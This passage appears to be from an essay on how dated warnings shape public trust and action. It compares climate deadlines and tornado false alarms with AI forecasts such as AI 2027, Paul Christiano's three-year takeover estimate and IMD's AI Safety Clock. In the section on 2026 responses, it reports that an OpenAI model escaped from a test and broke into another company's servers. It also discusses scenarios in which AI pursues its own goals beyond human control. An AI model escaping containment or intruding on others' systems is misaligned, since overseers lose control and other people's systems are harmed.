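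Lists such as CEI's invite another error because their compilers leave out the successes. Suppose two sources each make 100 forecasts, and the reliable one misses 30 dates while the unreliable one misses 90. A critic could list 20 misses by either, so a listener can't tell from the list alone whether the source is reliable. The listener also needs to know how many forecasts the source made.

Admitting uncertainty changes the calculation because it teaches listeners that reliable sources sometimes miss. If the first listener had believed that a reliable source misses only 5% of its dates, a single miss would have reduced the 80% to 18% instead of 57%. Speakers who name a date without a caveat encourage the belief that reliable sources rarely miss.

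A range of dates misses less often than a single date, but a miss damages trust more and a success builds it less. If a reliable source's range misses 10% of the time and an unreliable one's misses 60%, a miss lowers the first listener's confidence in the source to 40%. That is further than it falls after a missed single date, because a reliable source should rarely miss a range. If the range proves right, confidence rises only to 90%, compared with 97% after a correct single date, because even unreliable sources often get a range right. A range also takes longer to judge. Nobody can say that the IPCC's range of 2030 to 2052 for reaching 1.5°C was too early until 2052 has passed.

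Experiments suggest that stating the bounds of uncertainty increases trust even before anybody can check the forecast. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed predictions of sea level rise to a representative sample of Americans. People who read a best and a worst case along with the main prediction trusted scientists more than people who read the prediction alone. The benefit vanished when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2016) also found that including uncertainty estimates increased people's trust in climate projections.

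### False alarms in weather warnings

People may not follow Bayes' rule, and the best record of how they respond to false alarms comes from weather warnings. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), people who expected an electric shock and then heard that it was cancelled showed less fear at the next warning, which is the cry-wolf effect in its simplest form. Results outside the laboratory are mixed.

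About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of past warnings in each area that were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a comparable tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, presumably because people who had sat through many false alarms were slower to take shelter.

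JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found no such pattern in surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents' estimates of that rate were unrelated to it. On average, they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. In an earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), people in counties with more false alarms did take less action, though they too misjudged how common false alarms were.

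Simmons and Sutter's result is worth taking seriously because it is based on deaths, which are more convincing evidence than survey answers. However, they didn't observe anybody ignoring a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they didn't account for. It is also puzzling that false alarms would change the behaviour of people who cannot say how many there have been.

One false alarm seems to have little effect on whether people heed the next warning. In July 1996 officials evacuated part of the South Carolina coast before Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast that September, the earlier false alarm had little influence on who left, according to Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998). Residents may have understood that Bertha was a real threat that had gone elsewhere.

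LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how the rate of false alarms affects decisions. Participants played an official who decides each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but a slight reduction made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. A forecaster who can't avoid some errors may therefore do more good by stating the odds than by removing a few false alarms.

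Climate deadlines differ from storm warnings in ways that could make a false alarm more or less damaging to trust. About one in four tornado warnings comes true, so somebody who hears four a year will typically see one confirmed, which helps preserve trust. A 12-year climate deadline gives only one result, after 12 years. Taking shelter also takes half an hour, while climate policy can cost money for decades, so people have a stronger motive to seize on a false alarm about climate. Views on climate change are also often part of people's political identity, while views on the National Weather Service rarely are.

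However, the world keeps warming between one climate deadline and the next, while a tornado that fails to appear leaves no trace. A person who remembers a wrong prediction about the Arctic may also remember recent heatwaves. The weather studies make it less likely that a single expired date ruins a source's credibility, but they offer little guidance on a slogan that comes from many speakers and takes more than a decade to check.

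### Who trusts climate scientists

Americans already disagreed about how much to trust climate scientists before the "12 years" headlines. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 39% of adults had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. The figure was 70% among liberal Democrats and 15% among conservative Republicans.

Pew has measured trust in scientists in general more often. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest was 86% in January 2019, a few months after the headlines, and 87% in April 2020. It fell to 73% by October 2023 and recovered to 76% a year later. Most of the fall was among Republicans. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% to 38% between April 2020 and October 2023.

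The timing suggests that arguments over the pandemic, rather than over climate, caused the decline. Confidence in scientists held up in 2019, when the slogan was widespread, and fell sharply among Republicans only after governments closed schools and required vaccinations. Views of climate scientists in particular may have changed differently, but if the deadline had caused a large loss of confidence, these figures should have shown at least a faint sign of it.

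The partisan divide also has older roots. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat (2012) studied American surveys from 1974 to 2010 and found that conservatives trusted science more than liberals and moderates did at the start, and less than both by the end. The pattern is milder outside the United States. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) surveyed almost 70,000 people in 68 countries, who trusted climate scientists only slightly less than scientists in general.

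The share of a political party that trusts scientists can fall without anyone losing trust, because the party's membership changes. If 25 of a party's 50 members trust scientists and ten people who don't trust them join, the share drops from 50% to 42%. To find out who lost trust, pollsters have to question the same people more than once, but most of the figures above come from a new sample each time.

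An event somewhat like an expired deadline once damaged trust in climate scientists. In November 2009, hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the researchers of manipulating data. Official inquiries later cleared them of fraud. Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the affair reduced Americans' trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. So trust can fall quickly after a public embarrassment, and in this case it fell most among people whose politics already gave them reasons for doubt.

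No known study has tested whether an expired climate deadline did the same. Researchers would need to ask people before the date how much they trusted climate scientists and what they expected to happen then, and survey them again afterwards. The people most at risk of losing trust are those who trusted scientists and thought 2030 was the date of a catastrophe. A conservative who already distrusted climate scientists in 2016 may cite the expired deadline in 2031, but it will not have caused that distrust.

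## Dated AI warnings and how people have responded to them

Nobody can yet survey people before and after a famous AI warning expires, because the best-known dates are still in the future. Most of those dates also differ from "12 years" because forecasters are predicting the year in which AI will reach some level of ability, or a period in which people might lose control of it, and they often don't say when anyone has to act.

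### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at every task. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and things turn out better.

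Kokotajlo and his co-authors called *AI 2027* one of many possible futures. They thought the progress they described for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine, even if it is improbable.

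The year in the title was the one the group thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it now defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Readers can easily mistake that year for the group's median, the date by which it thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and each of the next five years 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but the total reaches 50% only at the end of 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

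Some launch coverage conveyed the uncertainty. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the work "a detailed fictional scenario". Editors were less careful in January 2026, after the group published a new forecasting model. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* told readers that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, three years earlier than in the scenario, and the *Daily Mirror* offered to reveal "exactly how long is left".

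*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, lists errors in newspaper coverage of the group's forecasts. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one. For the invented forecaster above, that comparison would show a delay of more than two years even if the forecast had not changed. Some newspapers also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's more cautious settings in the model.

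### Dates that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI did move later between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to December 2030, but the delay was smaller than many readers must have assumed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and two later updates show the group's forecasts then beginning to shift back to earlier dates.

| When | What Kokotajlo was forecasting | Date |
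|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI (median) | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | AGI (median) | About 2050 |
| December 2022 | AGI (median) | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI (median) | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI (median) | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers (median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
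| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a slight change in August. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a large change in November, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause.

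Their main evidence was a report from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI itself now accounts for roughly 80% of the extra speed, but said this guess was very uncertain. METR also removed from the public version some of its evidence that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change, which is a key step in the argument.

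Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

Progress on other measures was slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. This does not contradict the November estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, because the grading compared many separate quantities with the scenario. As of early December 2026, it is too early to call the scenario right or wrong.

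### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. His statement at the time warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*), and in November he gave a specific number of years.

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he presented as his most important point. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover Christiano meant AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them. He put the chance at roughly even if companies develop AI as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments might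 intervene. He placed much of the risk towards the end of the three years or later, but also saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months.

A week later he gave estimates for the shorter period in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview in which he spoke as a private citizen. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Without a slowdown, he thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, within the year.

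These figures are easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) points out that they cover different periods and that the higher one depends on what companies do. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), so the estimate near 50% assumes that companies act more recklessly.

Other coverage was less exact. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, used the one-year figure. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, wrote of a "rapidly collapsing safety timeline". The table compares the headlines, and in Wells' case the subtitle.

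| Headline | Probability | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes: "Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Constantin: "the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%" | Kept | Kept | None attached to this figure |
| Patel: "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government" | Became "could" | Kept | Dropped |
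| Field: "three-year alarm bell" | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Gibbs: "AI accident is most likely reason you will die" | Changed | Dropped | Dropped |
| Wells: "AI will probably kill most of us" | Changed | Dropped | Dropped |

The last two headlines come from the same remark. Christiano told the audience that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. "Probably kill most of us" is a much stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death need not be a probable one. If somebody had a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident and a smaller chance of dying from any other single cause, AI would be the most likely cause, but they would still have a 70% chance of dying of something else.

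In 2018 the *Guardian*'s editors kept the number of years but replaced a range of risks with one catastrophe. Several editors of stories about Christiano mentioned the catastrophe but left out the number of years. An undated warning cannot expire, but it also gives no reason to act this year.

Christiano's three years run until November 2029. According to Constantin, the evidence that changed his mind included METR's report and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. That evidence supports his claim about the speed of progress, but it is less relevant to whether fast progress would end in a takeover, which is the part many critics doubt.

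### A clock without a date

The closest AI equivalent of the Climate Clock is the *AI Safety Clock* from IMD, a Swiss business school. It shows the danger from AI that operates outside human control as minutes to midnight. IMD set it at 29 minutes in September 2024. A year later it stood at 20, after the largest single move so far (IMD, 2025). In March 2026 IMD moved it to 18, citing AI agents in ordinary businesses and the military use of AI (IMD, 2026).

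IMD does not forecast when its clock will reach midnight. It calls the time symbolic and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not exist. Someone could still treat the clock as a countdown. The hands moved 11 minutes in 18 months, and at that rate they would cover the remaining 18 minutes in another 29 months, reaching midnight in August 2028. But IMD sets the hands by combining data from over 1,000 websites with expert judgement, and new regulation could move them back. The clock therefore resembles the Doomsday Clock far more than the display in Union Square, which counts down whatever anyone does.

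The school says its aim is to raise awareness rather than alarm. No known study has tested whether the clock raises either. Because midnight has no date, no one can check the clock's March setting against later progress as they could a forecast.

### Who has acted

No dated AI warning is known to have drawn crowds like those at the climate strikes of 2019. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, a protest in Washington in late 2026 draws only 10,000 people, and the public worries mainly about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns centred on human extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

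The most visible response in 2026 came from inside the AI companies, and *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes how it unfolded. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI may improve itself. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge.

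Coxon's warning can't have caused the letter, which came first. It may have hastened the pledges, but a strong rival explanation is that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test earlier in the summer and broken into another company's servers. Climate researchers have the same difficulty separating the effect of the 2018 slogan from the effect of that year's summer heat. A pledge is also a small response to a claim about the end of humanity. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point* that people in the industry were finding it hard to turn warnings into action.

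Campaigners have also used the warnings in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The complaint relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. A prediction that does little to mobilize the public can still be useful as evidence, since a company will struggle to dismiss its own chief executive's warning as alarmist. The plaintiffs need the admission of danger, whether or not it includes a date.

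Americans already favoured slowing AI down two years before *AI 2027* was published. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 51% would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, reported that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

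The three pollsters asked different questions, so their figures do not form a trend. The Pew Research Center has repeated one question. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 50% in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out. Using ChatGPT, or reading about it, seems to have changed more minds than *AI 2027* did. These polls all predate the warnings of autumn 2026, which reached more people and came from better-known insiders.

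Supporting a rule in a survey takes little effort. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and also recorded whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about jobs and wanted a good deal of government action, but that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. That gives AI campaigners a chance to win support across political divides, which climate campaigners in America lost long ago.

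### Experiments with near and distant AI dates

One experiment comes close to testing a dated AI warning. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave American adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, one group read that this AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060, while a control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and rated their worry and their support for policies such as limits on automation.

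Menon and Zhang expected the near dates to increase demand for retraining or a basic income. People moved their estimates of when automation would happen a little earlier, but their support for policy hardly changed, ScienceBlog reports. The distant date, 2060, raised worry about job loss the most.

ScienceBlog attributes this to credibility. A reader who finds 2026 absurd may dismiss the whole forecast, while 2060 sounds like something an expert might know. The pattern resembles the New York experiment, in which US conservatives supported climate policy most after reading about 2066. Low credibility would also explain why beliefs changed so little, since a warning that people immediately reject can neither mobilize nor discourage them.

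With 2,440 participants in four groups, about 610 people read each version. A study of that size is usually too small to detect an effect of three or four percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and the most-cited climate messages had effects of only one to four points. So a large effect of near dates is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. The experiment was also about losing jobs to AI, and readers might respond differently to warnings about losing control of the planet, which is a less familiar fear.

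Forecasts from 2026 suggest that near dates still sound implausible to most people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median answer was 2028 among people with outstanding forecasting records, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

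The public's forecast for 8-hour tasks is hard to reconcile with its forecast for the end of 2026. The median respondent expected AI to manage 3-hour tasks by then, up from 1.5 hours in April, which is a doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, AI would reach 8 hours by the end of 2027, after about 1.4 more doublings. People may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the ten extra years in their answer look much like the trouble with exponential growth that Trippenbach and colleagues describe.

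Other experiments have varied the kind of danger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is doing now, such as discrimination and misinformation, as critics often argue. That criticism is close to Asayama's worry that a climate deadline causes "tunnelling". In three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in all, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

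Because the sample is so large, this is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't push out another in a reader's mind. "The public discourse shouldn’t be ‘either-or’," Gilardi told the University of Zurich. The experiments don't show what happens in a parliament or a foundation, where an hour or a dollar spent on one problem is not available for another. In a review of the evidence, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists competition for funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled.

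Officials' views on AI may be harder to change than the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a survey in which half the officials were given a prompt about AI's long-term effects. The prompt made no significant difference to how officials rated AI's likely effect on the country up to the year 2100.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This fits the evidence that the public worries most about the present. But two of the lead authors work for a foundation that campaigns on AI. Also, a message that raises concern about chatbots and loneliness may not create support for a treaty on superintelligence.

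No known experiment compares a dated AI warning with the same warning without a date. Menon and Zhang's control group had no timeline and may have had no forecast either, so their study cleanly compares only near dates with distant ones. A better test would give everyone Christiano's description of a takeover and change only whether it ends with "within three years", "by November 2029", or no timeframe. Half of each group could also read about an action they could take. Researchers would then ask whether people had signed a petition, whether they thought anyone could still stop a takeover, and whom they would believe in 2030.

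### Too late, or impossible to stop?

Yale and George Mason universities ask in their polls whether it is already too late to do anything about global warming, but no well-known series of polls includes that question about AI. Pollsters have instead measured pessimism about AI. In May 2026, 68% of Americans agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years and 11% disagreed, according to Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026). In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

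These answers, like the Democrats' doubts about climate policy, are predictions about what people in power will choose. The same Pew survey found that 55% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which suggests they had not given up on getting it.

Climate fatalists think the damage is already locked in, but few people can think that about AI, because the takeover they fear has not happened. AI fatalists instead think nobody can stop it, because if one company pauses, its rivals will carry on, and if America pauses, China will. That is a judgement about other people, much like the resignation and distrust that players gave as reasons for not contributing in Barrett and Dannenberg's games.

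People who issue dated warnings usually argue against that belief. Tang, for example, says in a title that there is still time. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months. He told Patel's audience that if the methods leak, a company that later slows down for safety will be overtaken. He also thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

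The probabilities should also help, provided people hear them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Amodei's is 10–25% and Geoffrey Hinton's is 10–20%, which leaves at least a 75% chance of avoiding one. Only an estimate like researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves almost no chance. If an editor cuts "10%" from a headline, readers miss the odds that make action worthwhile.

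In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading that AI would arrive in two years did not noticeably reduce support for policy. Support should have fallen if having so little time had convinced many people that the effort was useless. This is weak evidence against fatalism, because readers may not have believed the date, and the researchers did not ask them whether it was too late.

### Hype, hoaxes and moving dates

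Some people distrusted AI warnings before any predicted date had passed. In September 2026 President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Yann LeCun, who like Hinton is a pioneer of the field, thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. Hinton himself calls anyone's probability of doom "a wild guess". In Lauren Howe and colleagues' experiment on sea level rise, a similar admission cancelled the trust that scientists gained by giving a range, so Hinton's admission could reduce trust in him too.

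Critics of AI warnings also question motives. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this argument, which assumes that talk of extinction caused the boom in investment. A simpler account is that ChatGPT caused the boom, and that the boom made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, it would not follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms.

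This reply deals with the effect of the warnings, but listeners can still doubt the people giving them. Climate scientists did not run oil companies, whereas many of the people who warn about AI build it, own shares in it or, like Christiano, sit on the board of a body that oversees it. A listener may reasonably wonder why they continue. But insiders also know things that outsiders don't, and those who resign, as Coxon and Kokotajlo did, give up money to speak out.

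People already use revised dates as evidence in the argument over AI warnings. After the January 2026 revision, a *Guardian* story began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner reprinted it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called his forecast date for superintelligence a deadline, which makes a changed forecast sound like an extension granted to someone who is late.

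News sites can report a forecast as current after the forecaster has revised it. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) reported on a small news site, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2034, and presented this as a sign that AI was progressing slowly. But his median in January had been December 2030, and by October his group had moved its dates earlier twice. The announcement that 2027 looked likely after all came four weeks after the article. This example from one minor site shows only that outdated forecasts can be reported as current, and nobody has measured how many readers know about the delay but not the reversal.

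No known study has measured whether the revisions reduced trust in AI researchers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of people who changed their forecasts after METR's report, has a section on the many who remain sceptical. Their doubts predate the latest revision, so it can't have caused them.

### Where AI differs from climate

Predicting when something will happen is more likely to cause distrust than setting a deadline for action. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, scientists can explain that it was a target date for cutting emissions. Somebody who says that AI will replace human researchers in 2027 cannot give a similar explanation if that does not happen. Stating the time left instead of a date adds another risk, because anyone still repeating "within three years" in 2028 has moved the predicted date to 2031.

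An arrival date can also encourage fatalism if people repeat it without the assumption behind it. Lifland and colleagues gave 2027 as the arrival date on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they published the forecast to argue for slowing it down. A reader who sees only the date may conclude that the event is coming whatever anyone does.

Regularly revising dates also makes distrust more likely, at least among people who see only the headlines. A good forecaster should change a date when METR publishes surprising evidence, just as the Berlin institute was right to reset its Carbon Clock, but each change gives critics something else to quote. Kokotajlo's group limits the damage by publishing all its old forecasts and grading its own predictions, so careful readers can see that the dates moved in both directions. Bringing a date closer may also mobilize people, as the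 November revision was meant to. Climate deadlines rarely produce such news because the dates usually stay fixed.

AI forecasts should often be easier to check than climate deadlines, which could raise or lower trust. The 2018 climate deadline can be checked only once, after 12 years, whereas AI forecasters make predictions that others can check within months. This makes AI dates more like storm warnings, where people can keep trusting a source that is often right despite some false alarms. A run of correct forecasts about what AI can do could make people more likely to take the next warning seriously and mobilize. A run of misses would make them less likely to do so, and the effect would be faster than for climate.

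The most important dates are exceptions. Outsiders may be unable to verify whether a company would rather keep its AI than its human researchers, and METR has already had to withhold evidence. A takeover is the other exception because, as with Rode and Fischbeck's apocalypses, the public can easily observe only that it has not happened. By Bayes' rule, a year without a takeover should only slightly reduce confidence in Christiano's estimate. Someone who was 50% sure that his figure of 10% was right, when the alternative was 1%, should still be about 48% sure after that year. Few people reason like this, and after a headline such as "AI takeover next year" many will simply count the prediction as wrong.

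An AI takeover is also more likely than warming to have a single point of no return. Mann and Ritchie can tell people that every tenth of a degree matters, but nobody can promise that it will still be worth acting after humans have lost control for good. Before that point, this makes mobilization likelier, because preventing the whole loss is worth a great deal. In laboratory games, groups that did not know when the game would end contributed earlier, and nobody knows when the time to prevent a takeover would run out. But cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much effort was needed, and AI researchers disagree widely about that. Once people suspect that the point of no return has passed, fatalism becomes a consistent conclusion. They might reach it too early, since they could be unable to tell whether that point has passed.

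Ordinary people have fewer obvious things to do about AI than about climate change, which makes fatalism or avoidance more likely and mobilization less likely. Somebody worried about the climate can fly less, eat less beef or plant trees, and even a small act may keep them from feeling helpless. Giving up a chatbot does almost nothing to slow a company's research. The fear-message model predicts that people who are frightened and see no useful response will stop listening. The remaining options are mostly political, namely signing petitions, writing to representatives, voting and protesting. The best message in the American climate megastudy increased those actions by telling people that most of their fellow citizens agreed with them and that collective action works. An AI campaign could truthfully say that most citizens agree, but it has fewer victories to show that collective action works.

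The few thousand employees of the leading AI companies are better placed to act than the public. They can refuse work, resign, sign letters or argue for a pause, and there are so few of these companies that a small group of employees might change what happens. A near date should therefore mobilize insiders more than the public. Events in 2026 fit this prediction, though insiders also saw the evidence first and may have been responding to that alone rather than to the date.
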